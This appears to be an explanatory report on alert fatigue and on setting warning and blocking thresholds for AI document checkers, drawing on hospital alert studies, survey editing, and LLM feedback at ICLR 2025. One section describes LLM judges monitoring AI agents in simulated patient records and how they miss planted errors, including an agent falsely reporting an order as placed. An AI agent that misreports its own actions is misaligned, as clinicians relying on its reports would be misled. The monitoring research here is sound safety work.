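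A severe label doesn't guarantee that clinicians will act on an alert. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 "very severe" alerts. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases, which suggests that most of the alerts were graded too severely. One combination of blood thinners caused about half of all the alerts, so correcting the rule for that combination could have greatly improved the top class. The Patient Safety Solutions newsletter *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* contrasts Paterno and colleagues' findings with a study of electronic prescribing in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than milder ones.

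The Baltimore hospital switched off its intermediate interaction alerts and kept the severe ones. Among orders that set off a single alert, interaction alerts fell from 19,217 to 4,461 in five months, and the acceptance rate rose from 2.1% to 3.9%. The number of accepted interaction alerts fell from 398 to 175. The change spared staff nearly 15,000 interruptions and may well have been worthwhile, though nobody knows how many of the roughly 220 lost acceptances mattered. The higher acceptance rate may not mean that staff paid more attention to severe alerts, because the hospital couldn't separate severe from intermediate alerts in the earlier period. All alerts had also appeared in the same font and colour.

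*Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019), a review of 39 articles on medication alerts, gives tiering even less support. Hussain and colleagues excluded blocks because they wanted to know how prescribers respond when they are free to refuse. Tiering did not appear to increase acceptance. Only adapting alerts to professional roles did, for instance by sending some of them to a pharmacist who then advised the doctor. Pop-ups that interrupted prescribers had an average acceptance of 39%, compared with 62% for the alternatives. However, this comparison rests on only 22 studies from different hospitals, and Hussain and colleagues judged the individual features by looking at a plot, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit from tiering.

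Designers can also grade alerts by likelihood, which corresponds to an AI checker's confidence. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) had participants respond to alarms while doing a second task. Some had an ordinary on/off alarm, and others had one that indicated how likely a real problem was. Participants with the graded alarm trusted it more, followed its alarms more often and did better on both tasks. When participants could check the underlying data, they handled the alarms better with either system, but those with the ordinary alarm did worse on the second task, presumably because they spent too much time checking.

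The study was a laboratory simulation, not document work, but it supports showing confidence to users, who can often check a flag against a source document. It doesn't support using confidence in place of severity. If users learn that pale flags are usually wrong, they may skip a serious one, such as the flag about penicillin.

### Why alerts end up in the top class

The person at the hospital who requests an alert has good reasons to grade it high. If the alert doesn't interrupt the doctor and a patient comes to harm, people will ask why it didn't. If it interrupts unnecessarily, clinicians across the hospital lose a few seconds at a time, and nobody traces the lost time to the person who requested the alert. This is likely to lead to class inflation, where more and more alerts move into the top class until that class means very little.

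Interviews at Brigham and Women's fit this account. For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) spoke to 15 clinicians who receive alerts and seven people who help to approve, design or maintain them. The clinicians wanted interruption to be proportionate to how critical the alert was. One accepted a prominent alert for a higher safety risk, even if "you must respond to it before you can move on". The clinicians also tolerated more false alarms when the danger was greater.

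Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows the limits of tolerating false alarms. The clinicians thought that sepsis alerts should catch nearly every case, even if that meant false alarms, but they also called these alerts typical of unhelpful ones. One did not believe that an alert had ever helped them catch a new case. A condition can thus deserve the highest severity while its alerts are wrong too often to justify an interruption, and a single scale cannot represent both.

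People on the committees that approve alerts described pressure in the other direction. Safety leaders feared a missed case more than an unnecessary alert, and some did not trust clinicians to do the right thing without an alert. New alerts often followed an accident or a new regulation. A pop-up was also cheaper than fixing the process behind the error, for example by hiring pharmacy technicians to check medicine lists. Khan and Schnipper add that companies supplying alert content want a complete inventory, so that nobody can fault them for leaving something out. Most of the hospital's current alerts came bundled from these suppliers and were not sorted into tiers by how critical they were.

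The hospital rarely removes an alert once it is in use. Its information systems team meets monthly to look at alerts with very low acceptance, usually 1% or less, and takes some of them back to the committee that approved them. That committee usually recommended the alerts too, and is often reluctant to give them up. The hospital has thousands of interrupting alerts and retires between zero and two a month. At two a month, retiring even 2,000 alerts would take more than 80 years. The wider administration also counted an alert as successful if it fired as designed, whether or not anyone found it useful.

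These are the views of 22 people at one hospital. Most of the roughly 450 people invited did not reply, so those with strong feelings about alerts may be overrepresented. But the incentives they describe also exist outside hospitals. A legal department that asks for a check on contracts will take the blame for a missed clause, while other departments lose time to it.

Somebody other than the alert's owner should therefore have the final say on its class. The hospital already runs new alerts in a "silent mode" for up to a month, recording when they would fire without showing them to anyone. A grading group could use those records to check the proposed class against real cases before any clinician sees the alert. Guidance on industrial alarms suggests a rough distribution of about 5% high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. These percentages would be useful as a trigger for review, because an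 owner who wants to add an alert to a crowded top class would have to explain which other alert deserves its place less. They shouldn't be strict limits, since some documents do contain many dangerous errors.

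## Choosing the thresholds for warning and blocking

Once a hospital has graded its errors by severity, it still has to decide how likely it must be that a flag is correct before the system warns a doctor or blocks a letter. A simple calculation gives a threshold for each. It leaves out a good deal, and the numbers below are invented, but it shows what a hospital would have to measure.

### A model with two thresholds

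Suppose an AI checker has found a possible error in a discharge letter. The hospital can let the letter go, warn the doctor or block the letter. The best choice depends on these quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the flag is right.
- *H* is the harm if the error is released, here in pounds.
- *w* and *b* are the costs per flag of a warning and of a block, including staff time and delay.
- *r* and *s* are the shares of true errors that somebody corrects after a warning and after a block.

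If nobody else would catch the error, the expected costs are:

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | pH |
| Warn | w + p(1 − r)H |
| Block | b + p(1 − s)H |

A warning is worth showing when the harm it prevents, prH, is greater than its cost, w. A block prevents a further p(s − r)H of harm and costs a further b − w. This gives the two thresholds:

warn when p > w ÷ (rH)

block rather than warn when p > (b − w) ÷ ((s − r)H)

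Say a warning costs £2 of a doctor's time and a block costs £40. Doctors correct half of the true errors after a warning and 95% after a block, because a few will change something just to satisfy the software. The thresholds are then:

| Harm if released | Cost of a block | Warn above | Block above |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2,000 | £40 | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| £50 | £40 | 8% | Never (169%) |
| £2,000 | £1,500 | 0.2% | Never (166%) |

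A threshold above 100% means that a block isn't justified even when the flag is certain to be correct. If a block costs £40, this applies to any error that does less than about £84 of harm. In the last row, the block is expensive because it causes a delay, for instance when a patient can't go home without the medicines and occupies a bed for another night.

The case for blocking is stronger in this model than one might expect. In the discharge letter example, 32% of the flags were right, so if every error did £2,000 of harm, the hospital should block all 140 flagged letters. Blocking them would cost £5,320 more than issuing warnings and prevent about £40,000 more harm. But warnings would be the better choice if holding a letter cost more than about £290, and few hospitals are likely to know what holding a letter costs them.

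The cost of a block also depends on whether the doctor can clear it alone. If she only has to fill in an empty box, a block might cost £5, and blocking for a £50 error, which was never worthwhile before, becomes worthwhile at a threshold of 13%. It therefore makes sense for form software to block trivial omissions. Wrongly blocking a letter over a correct dose costs much more, because she needs a colleague to release it.

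If doctors correct fewer than about 5% of the true errors they are warned about, a warning is never the best choice in this example, and the hospital should either block or not intervene.

### When weak flags weaken the others

A warning threshold of 0.2% is too low to be practical. At that threshold, a doctor could see 499 false warnings for every correct one, and she would probably not keep correcting half of the true errors. The model treats r as fixed, but people respond less to warnings when more of them are false.

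The checker in the discharge letter example flagged 45 of the 50 letters with errors. If doctors correct half of the flagged errors, they fix 22.5 on average. A higher threshold might flag only 36 of these letters but raise far fewer false alarms. If doctors then correct 80% of the flagged errors, they fix 28.8 on average, so patients are better off even though the checker misses 14 errors instead of five. The 80% is a guess, but the higher threshold leads to more corrections as long as doctors correct more than 62.5% of the errors it flags.

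A further false flag therefore does more harm than taking up reading time. Suppose that it lowers r by a tenth of a percentage point for the 45 true flags. At £2,000 per error, that costs £90, on top of the £2 of reading time already in the formula, and raises the warning threshold from 0.2% to 9.2%. Nobody would know the drop in r this precisely, but even a tiny drop outweighs the reading time.

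A hospital therefore can't set the warning threshold by looking at flags one at a time. It has to try two or three settings and count how many errors doctors correct under each, rather than how many the checker flags.

### Earlier uses in medicine, software and statistics

The two thresholds have a well-known precedent in medicine. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, asked when a doctor should treat a patient who may have a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below a "testing" threshold, and treat without further tests if it is above a "test-treatment" threshold. A test is worthwhile only between the two, where its result can change the decision. Pauker and Kassirer calculated both thresholds from the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment.

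A warning resembles the test because it prompts the doctor to look again before anyone acts. In *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, Mungan objects that the original thresholds assume a test with fixed sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears). Many tests give a number rather than a yes or no, and the best cut-off for that number depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. Mungan argues that ignoring this leads doctors to test too little. Treating r as fixed is a similar simplification, but it errs towards too many warnings.

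Software designers took up the idea in the 1990s. LookOut, a Microsoft program, read the email a user had opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, derived two thresholds for it from the value of each outcome. If the probability was below both thresholds, LookOut did nothing. If it was between them, LookOut asked the user, and if it was above both, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Users could change the values or set the thresholds themselves.

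Horvitz gave wanted and unwanted help separate values, so his model can account for a block that does more harm when the flag is wrong. He also pointed out that these values change with the situation. An interruption is more disruptive when the user is deep in another task, which raises the threshold for acting. Failing to help may do more harm when she is in a hurry, which lowers the threshold. A checker could likewise hold its weaker flags until the doctor has finished writing a sentence.

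Official statistics may be the closest parallel, because statisticians also have to decide which of thousands of documents deserve a person's time. Checking every figure in every survey return is slow, and most corrections make no noticeable difference to the published totals. Staff may even "correct" unusual figures that were right. The alternative is selective editing, where people review only the records most likely to contain an error that matters. A common score for this appears in de Waal (2008), in *An overview of statistical data editing*:

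score = weight × |reported value − expected value|

The weight is the number of firms the record represents in the estimate, and the expected value may come from the firm's previous return. The score multiplies how suspicious a figure looks by how much influence it has. Suppose a manufacturer reports turnover of €12 million when the office expected €10 million, and a shop reports €300,000 when the office expected €100,000. If the manufacturer represents five firms and the shop twenty, their scores are €10 million and €4 million. The office should check the manufacturer first, although the shop's figure looks much stranger.

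Other offices use a separate measure of suspicion. The method in Statistics Sweden's *Improving macro editing in Intrastat* ranks possible errors by combining suspicion with effect on the statistics, which is close to ranking flags by p × H. Statistics Sweden also says that the checks need a high hit rate whether or not an office edits selectively, so ranking doesn't make up for inaccurate checks.

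To set the cut-off, an office can test different values on a past survey for which it has both raw and corrected data. It sorts the records by score, replaces the top 10%, say, with their corrected versions, and measures how far the totals still are from the fully corrected ones. It tries other percentages until the remaining error is small compared with the sampling error. Some offices set no cut-off and work down the list until time or money runs out.

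A hospital could do the same with last year's letters if it kept both the drafts and the pharmacists' corrections. It should be stricter about what it lets through, though, because an overdose for one patient doesn't offset an underdose for another, whereas small random errors in survey returns tend to cancel out in the total.

More sophisticated scores do not always work better. De Waal describes limited tests in which statistical models estimated where the influential errors were in a Dutch construction survey. Most did worse than the traditional score. One did slightly better, but Statistics Netherlands had not adopted it because it was complex and its rules were hard to understand.

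### Turning confidence into a probability

Both formulas use p, which is easy to obtain for some flags. De Waal distinguishes "hard" rules, which every correct record satisfies, from "soft" ones, which most correct records satisfy. If profit and costs don't add up to turnover, at least one figure must be wrong, so p is practically 100%. If a mother is less than 15 years older than her child, the record is probably wrong, but somebody has to check.

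Most flags from a language model are of the soft kind. The model can attach a confidence to each flag if the prompt asks for one, but it generates that number in the same way as the rest of its text, so the number may be inaccurate. It can be used as p only if somebody has checked that it is calibrated, meaning that flags with a stated confidence of 90% are right about 90% of the time.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested whether six language models could tell when an AI agent had made a mistake while working in a patient record. The models were supposed to give the probability that the agent's actions were unsafe. Many of them labeled the actions safe but gave a high number, apparently as a measure of confidence in that verdict. A blocking threshold applied to those numbers would have blocked the cases that the models had labeled safe.

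Ghafouri realigned the numbers with the verdicts and then measured the average gap between the stated confidence and the share of correct verdicts. The gap ranged from 3 percentage points for one model to 19 for a smaller model of the same family, so a hospital can't reuse one model's threshold of, say, 80% for another. Most cases in the test set also contained a planted error, so the gaps could be quite different on ordinary documents.

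A score trained on past corrections can behave like a probability. Forteza and García-Uribe (2025), in *A Score Function to Prioritize Editing in Household Survey Data*, trained a model on two rounds of a Spanish survey of household finances. It estimated the chance that an interview contained errors or omissions serious enough for someone to contact the household again. The first four columns below come from their results on interviews not used in training, and the last is calculated from them.

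| Review cases scoring above | Share reviewed | Sensitivity | Precision | Precision among the added cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 10.1% | 31.2% | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| 0.20 | 25.3% | 55.9% | 36.8% | 27% |
| 0.14 | 40.1% | 71.1% | 29.5% | 17% |
| 0.10 | 56.8% | 84.1% | 24.6% | 13% |

The last column is a rough calibration test, and the score passes it. About 13% of the cases scoring between 0.10 and 0.14 needed another call, as did about 17% of those scoring between 0.14 and 0.20. The column also shows why average precision is the wrong number to compare with a threshold. At the lowest setting, nearly a quarter of all reviewed cases were worth reviewing, but only about one in eight of the cases added by that setting were.

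For a language model's flags, a hospital can build such a table itself. It runs the checker in silent mode on recent letters, and reviewers who can't see the stated confidence decide which flags are right. An invented result might look like this:

| Stated confidence | Flags reviewed | Right | Calibrated p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 200 | 110 | 55% |
| 70–89% | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| 50–69% | 200 | 6 | 3% |

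For a £2,000 error and a £40 block, the hospital would block in the top two bands and warn in the lowest. For a £50 error, it would warn in the top two and show nothing in the lowest. But only six of the 200 flags in the lowest band were right, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. That range includes the blocking threshold of 4.2%, so the hospital should review more flags before deciding how to treat that band. It should also make a separate table for each important type of error, because a checker that is usually right about dates may usually be wrong about doses.

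Calibration can also go out of date. When Forteza and García-Uribe applied their score to the next round of the survey, it ranked the cases almost as well as before. But only 10% of households now needed another call, compared with 16.5% in the earlier data, so the same scores probably overstated the risk. Changing the model can have a more abrupt effect. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI checker that passed 97% of texts as factually accurate until a supplier upgraded the model behind it. The pass rate fell to 11% in a day, although the texts were no less accurate. A hospital that used that checker to block letters would have stopped nearly all of them.

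Google Cloud's *Human-in-the-Loop Overview* describes a commercial service that extracts data from documents and uses confidence thresholds to limit how many go to human reviewers. This saves work, but confidence doesn't measure how much harm an error would do. Suppose the software is 80% sure of the amount on a €20 invoice and 98% sure of the amount on a €20,000 invoice. If those figures are calibrated and a misreading loses the whole amount, the expected losses are €4 and €400. With a threshold of 90%, a person would review only the €20 invoice.

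### Cutting false flags in educational AI

Rohlfs and colleagues give the most detailed account of what happens when a team raises its thresholds. MagicSchool, an American company that sells AI tools to schools, uses language models to check samples of the tools' output for problems such as false claims or mishandled signs of distress. A second model re-examined 140,000 failures that the checkers had reported over six months and confirmed only 6% of them. Analysts were spending their time on flags that revealed no real problem.

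The team chose a suitable model for each of 21 checkers. It had many of them judge the same text up to five times and raise a main alert only if the text failed every time. It also rewrote the instructions so that only clear failures counted. One checker had flagged excessive praise whenever a reply contained three flattering phrases, so it caught many replies that also gave specific corrections. The new version requires at least five such phrases and praise that visibly crowds out the teaching.

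On 2,482 invented test cases, the results were:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with at least one flag | 2,086 | 72 |
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Right flags | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

The checkers also caught all 570 blatant failures in a separate set that the team had written to test whether the new instructions were too lenient.

The drop in false flags is so large that it is probably real, but the exact figures are less certain. The team tuned the checkers on the same test cases it used to report the results, so the checkers may do worse on new cases. It reviewed the 4,002 old flags partly with fixed rules and the 88 new ones entirely by hand, so some of the rise from 24 to 43 correct flags may come from more careful reviewing. Rohlfs and colleagues also call 20 of the flags, those for incomplete answers, false in one place and correct in another. If those flags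 were correct, the new precision would be about 72%.

Nobody measured how many moderate failures the new checkers miss. It is reassuring that they caught every blatant case, but a stricter threshold does the least damage in those cases. The system also works offline, so a missed failure doesn't let through anything that a flag would have stopped. Rohlfs and colleagues say that the unanimous rule would be wrong for a system that moderates content as users see it. The same caution applies to a hospital that wants to catch errors before anyone signs the document. If a checker had a 90% chance of spotting a wrong dose on each of five independent runs, all five would flag it only 59% of the time.

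The runs are far from independent. For three of the most important checkers, going from one run to three cut the flags by only about 40%. If the false flags had been random slips, almost none would have survived three runs. The model evidently tends to make the same mistake about the same text, so five identical verdicts are much weaker evidence than five people agreeing. The team's own records suggest that the rewritten instructions accounted for most of the reduction in false flags.

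The split verdicts are still useful. The team records cases on which the runs disagree but keeps them out of the main queue, so it uses a lower threshold for recording a case and a higher one for queueing it. A document checker could similarly show split verdicts as notes in the margin and interrupt the user only for unanimous ones, provided an audit confirms that the unanimous flags are right more often.

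### Combining fixed rules with language models

Raising a threshold improves precision, but the checker misses more errors. Adding a different kind of checker can catch some of these. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs, in which an AI agent or a script had carried out a task in a simulated patient record system, and made 416 copies with one planted error each. A checker with fixed rules found 71% of the errors, and a majority of the six language models found 87%. Together they found 97%.

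The combination worked so well because the two had different blind spots:

| Planted error | Fixed rules | Majority of models |
|---|---|---|
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 0% | 100% |
| Order reported as placed but never sent | 100% | 90% |
| Test result or other value misreported | 70% | 35% |

Adding more language models helped less. All six together were only slightly better than the best single model at telling faulty runs from correct ones, because they mostly made the same mistakes.

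The 97% measures sensitivity, and the precision of the combination is unknown. Ghafouri accepted a run as correct only if it had passed the rule checker, so the rules could not raise a false alarm on it. They might raise many on ordinary work. For the best language model alone, Ghafouri calculated that 25% of warnings would be right if 1% of cases contained an error, and 63% if 5% did. The study also used short simulated tasks and actions in a record system rather than letters.

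When the models were given only the task and the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not distinguish them from faulty ones. With the full record, they flagged 6% to 8% of the correct runs. Changing the threshold cannot make up for missing evidence, so a checker for discharge letters should receive the medication chart and test results along with the letter.

Even when given the record, the models missed most of the misreported values. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for "safe" verdicts and found that in nine, the model had identified a value that contradicted the record but passed the case anyway. The hospital can avoid some of these misses by using a fixed rule for the comparison, as Weng and colleagues did for left and right. It could then warn when either the rule or the model flags an error, and block only for the kinds of flag that have met the higher threshold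 in an audit of its own letters.

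## Why advisory flags are ignored

The example with two thresholds assumed that doctors correct half of the true errors they are warned about. In practice they may correct far fewer. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, a review of 60 articles, cites studies in which health professionals overrode between 49% and 100% of medication alerts in routine care. We can't judge the alerts or the health professionals from these rates, because a doctor can ignore a flagged dose in four different ways.

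| What happened | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| She never saw the flag | It was in a side panel that she keeps closed | Another place, another moment or another recipient |
| She saw it but did not read it | She closed the pop-up by reflex | Fewer flags, and flags that look different from one another |
| She read it and rightly rejected it | The dose is unusual but intended | A better rule, or more information for the checker |
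| She read it and wrongly rejected it | She thought the dose was harmless | A clearer explanation, a second opinion or a block |

### What an override rate leaves out

In the discharge letter example, the checker flagged 140 letters, 45 of which contained a serious error. A doctor who read and correctly judged every flag would fix 45 letters and override 95 flags, an override rate of 68%. A doctor who acted on 45 flags at random, without reading any, would have the same override rate but would fix only about 14 of the errors and waste time on about 31 letters with no serious error.

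A hospital that told its doctors to get overrides down to 50% would be asking them to change at least 25 correct letters.

The logs can also miss overrides. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reports that many physicians dropped an order after an alert and then entered it again, so it counted an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override. A simple log would have recorded these cases as successful alerts.

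Watching people work gives better evidence of whether they read the alerts. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, observed prescribers on three cardiology wards of an English hospital and interviewed them afterwards. The prescribers overrode 69% of 199 alerts. Few hospitals could observe prescribers routinely, but hospitals could record how long each alert stays open to identify those that doctors close too quickly to have read, such as four lines of text closed in half a second.

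### How often the overrides were right

Several research teams have checked patients' records to judge whether overrides were justified. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that between 29.4% and 100% of overrides were appropriate. In their table of individual studies, the range is 83% to 100% for drug-allergy alerts and 0% to 84% for drug-interaction alerts.

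The low end of the overall range comes from *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, which studied alerts about drugs that are risky for patients with weak kidneys. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug-interaction alerts in primary care. The table compares both with a study of allergy alerts from Poly and colleagues' review.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Wrongly overridden, as a share of all alerts |
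|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | 78.2% | 29.4% | about 55% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 68.2% | about 19% |
| Drug allergy | 81.9% | 96.5% | about 3% |

The last column is a rough calculation. The 496 overrides sampled in the interaction study came from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, and the 289 in the kidney study came from only 35 prescribers, so neither sample represents the average doctor. Still, although doctors overrode kidney and allergy alerts about equally often, most of the kidney overrides were mistakes and hardly any of the allergy overrides were.

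The judges in these studies mostly agreed with one another (kappa was 0.79 or higher where the studies reported it). But they judged whether the prescription was defensible, not whether the doctor had read the alert. If a doctor closes an irrelevant alert unread, the override still counts as appropriate.

### One hospital system in early 2023

Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, counted alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system. From January to June 2023, its software generated 51.1 million alert events in the hospital setting, of which 3.7 million interrupted somebody. The other 92.7% were passive or never appeared on a screen, so most alert events may have had no response to measure.

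About 1,500 different alerts could interrupt staff, but eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode those eleven about 95% of the time and the rest 74.9% of the time. Eight of the eleven fired at a steady rate throughout, and together they produced about 1.05 million overrides in six months, about 5,800 a day. The analysis excludes drug-interaction and drug-allergy alerts, the subject of most other research.

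A panel of more than thirty clinicians, managers and technical staff discussed why people overrode these alerts. The most frequent alert warned physicians that nobody had verified the medicines a patient took at home. It fired 303,166 times, and staff took no action in 99% of cases. Pharmacists and physicians share the task of verifying these medicines. When a physician opened the medicine list before the pharmacist had finished, the alert appeared and the physician could do little except close it.

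Another alert prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment, and they overrode it 98% of the time. The panel explained that the alert was triggered by diagnoses such as depression anywhere in the patient's problem list, even if unrelated to the admission, and that it gave nurses no way to act on it. Four of the eight alerts existed for regulatory reasons, including one that required blood transfusion paperwork staff could not complete when it appeared.

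These explanations come from discussion, not from a review of patients' charts, so they don't show how many of the overrides were harmless. They suggest that fixing most of these alerts means changing when they fire or who receives them, which staff training wouldn't do.

An alert can also go wrong without anyone changing it. One of the other three alerts warned that a patient's isolation precautions didn't match the infection. Its overrides rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one location, just after the hospital stopped requiring everyone to wear a mask. The technical staff found no fault in the alert's logic. It had started as a surveillance tool for infection-control staff, and somebody had later changed it to interrupt nurses and doctors.

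### The same false alarm, again and again

Drug allergy alerts are probably the clearest case of flags that people learn not to read. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, analysed the alerts at a university hospital in Alabama in 2023. The software showed prescribers 101,492 alerts, an average of eleven for each patient who had any, and prescribers overrode 98.9% of them.

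The prescribed drug was the one on the patient's allergy list in only 9.7% of cases. The others concerned a related drug, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded allergy to morphine. In 70% of cases, the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert, and in 52% the patient had received it after somebody recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues treat these alerts as false positives and think software could safely suppress between 52% and 70% of all allergy alerts.

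That may be too optimistic, because a record that a nurse gave the drug doesn't prove that the patient tolerated it, and nobody checked the charts for reactions. Prescribers accepted only 1,074 alerts that year, and 718 of those were for drugs the patient had received before, so the broadest version of the rule would have removed them too. A hospital could start by suppressing only alerts for drugs the patient has taken since the allergy entry without a recorded reaction.

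The override rates hardly varied with the circumstances. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when there was no record of it. When the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, they still overrode 98.5%. People who weighed each alert would presumably have accepted noticeably more alerts about drugs that were new to the patient. It seems more likely that many prescribers had stopped reading than that nearly all of those alerts were irrelevant as well.

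Physicians at the hospital told Masud and colleagues informally that they often expect these allergy alerts and pick a meaningless reason to override them. The most common reason on record was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", even though the alerts were about allergies. A hospital that uses such reasons to judge whether overrides are appropriate may only be analysing which menu option physicians pick by default. Masud and colleagues also cite research in which inappropriate overrides carried about six times the risk of an adverse drug event, so the habit is dangerous when an alert is correct.

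### Crying wolf, habituation and bad timing

People respond less to an alarm that is often wrong, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In a laboratory experiment, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave participants alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten participants roughly matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability. When 25% of the alarms were true, for example, they responded to about 25% of all alarms.

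Responding to alarms only as often as they are true is an understandable compromise but a poor strategy. Someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones without checking should check either all of them or none, depending on how much work a check takes and how much harm a missed error does. A doctor who matched her responses to the discharge letter checker's accuracy would act on 32% of its flags, or 45 chosen at random, and fix about 14 errors.

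In hospitals, alert fatigue, in which people respond less after receiving many alerts of little use, is hard to separate from the cry-wolf effect because poor alerts tend to come in large numbers. In the kidney study, the 40 prescribers with more than 20 alerts each overrode 90.5% of them, while the others overrode 70% on average. That is consistent with fatigue, but the 40 may also have treated more patients with kidney disease and known more about it. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* lists the number of alerts per care provider among the factors that lower acceptance, but reports contradictory results for how often an alert appears. Only nine of the studies it covers tested an intervention, so most of this evidence is correlational.

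Habituation is a simpler process in which the brain responds less to a picture it has already seen, whether or not the picture's message is true. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) showed people computer security warnings in a brain scanner. Activity in visual areas fell markedly by the second viewing of the same warning, but fell less when the warning kept changing its appearance. A checker that puts every flag in the same red box will therefore lose users' attention even if its flags are correct. Varying the design can recover some of that attention, although the extra attention is wasted on false flags.

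Timing also affects whether people ignore a flag. Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016) found that people disregarded security messages far more often when the messages interrupted a task than when they appeared at a natural pause. The Mayo Clinic's alert about home medicines had a more basic timing problem, because it appeared before the physician could act on it. A document checker can usually avoid both problems by waiting until the writer has finished a section and the necessary facts are in the record.

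The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of trusting an alarm, which he called compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means feeling safe when it is silent. An override rate measures only compliance. In the simplest account, false alarms weaken compliance and missed problems weaken reliance, so a doctor could dismiss every flag and still assume that a letter without flags is fine. She would then get no benefit from the checker but still face its main danger, which is overlooking errors it didn't flag.

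Compliance (responding when the system raises a flag) and reliance (trusting the system when it raises none) are not fully independent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found in a simulated monitoring task that false alarms weakened both, while misses seemed to affect only reliance.

### Peer reviewers at ICLR 2025

Hospital logs show what people did with alerts but rarely what they would have done without them. A randomised study of peer review can show that. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, asks researchers to review papers others submit. For its 2025 conference, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet read new reviews and sent private suggestions to the reviewers. It looked for vague criticism, questions already answered in the paper and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions, so these were informational alerts.

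Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025) randomly assigned papers to groups in which none, half or all of the reviews were selected for feedback. This gave 22,467 selected reviews and 22,364 controls. The system sent feedback on 18,946 of the selected reviews. It found nothing to improve in most of the others, and withheld some feedback because it failed automatic quality tests.

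The feedback clearly caused some reviewers to revise. Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback and 9.4% of the control reviews. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the first figure leaves out reviews that were selected for feedback but received none. But even if none of those had been updated, the rate among all selected reviews would be 22.4%, more than twice the control rate.

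The feedback also left most reviews unchanged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that generated the feedback, also checked the revised reviews and classified 12,222 of the 69,836 suggestions (about 17.5%) as adopted. In *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, Zou and Thakkar take this as a sign that many reviewers found the suggestions helpful. That is a reasonable reading, but more than 57,000 suggestions had no visible effect. Because the figures count only edits, they don't distinguish reviewers who never opened the message from those who read it carefully and disagreed.

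The suggestions that reviewers did adopt seem to have been good ones. Two researchers compared 100 pairs of reviews without knowing which version came first, and they preferred the revised version 89% of the time. However, these reviewers had adopted most of the suggestions they received, so the result is little evidence of whether the ignored suggestions were good.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report some of the missing reasons in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*. They surveyed 51 of the reviewers and interviewed nine. Everyone in the sample had used the feedback, so the study can't show how many reviewers never looked at it. Of the 51, 78.4% had meant to revise their review and 56.9% had done so. The second figure is about twice the rate in the randomised study, so these participants were probably unusually willing.

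Even they had plenty of complaints. Several found the suggestions generic or redundant. One said, "I do really check the AI feedback, but I just ignore it". Another had told the authors to add an experiment and explained why, and the system then suggested he also ask why they hadn't done it. He also disliked getting criticism after he had finished, saying, "Once I've finished writing, I won't go back and revise again". A third said he didn't act on the suggestions because he was lazy.

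More experienced reviewers were somewhat less likely to revise. Chen and colleagues suggest that these reviewers were confident in their first judgement. They may have been right, or just harder to persuade. Nobody compared the quality of their unrevised reviews with that of the others.

In the randomised study, reviewers who submitted well before the deadline were more likely to update their reviews than those who submitted near it or late. Organised people may revise more anyway, but acting on a suggestion takes more effort once the work feels finished than it does during drafting.

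### Translators and highlighted errors

Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, tested flags inside the text. They recruited 42 professional translators, 24 of whom did the main task of correcting machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. The texts were 64 short documents, some medical abstracts and some social media posts. In each language, one group saw plain text. Two other groups saw possible errors highlighted, one by a model trained on human error marks and the other by a method based on the translation system's own uncertainty.

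For the last group, Sarti and colleagues highlighted the passages that at least two of three other professionals had changed when correcting the same texts. This was meant to show the best that flags could do.

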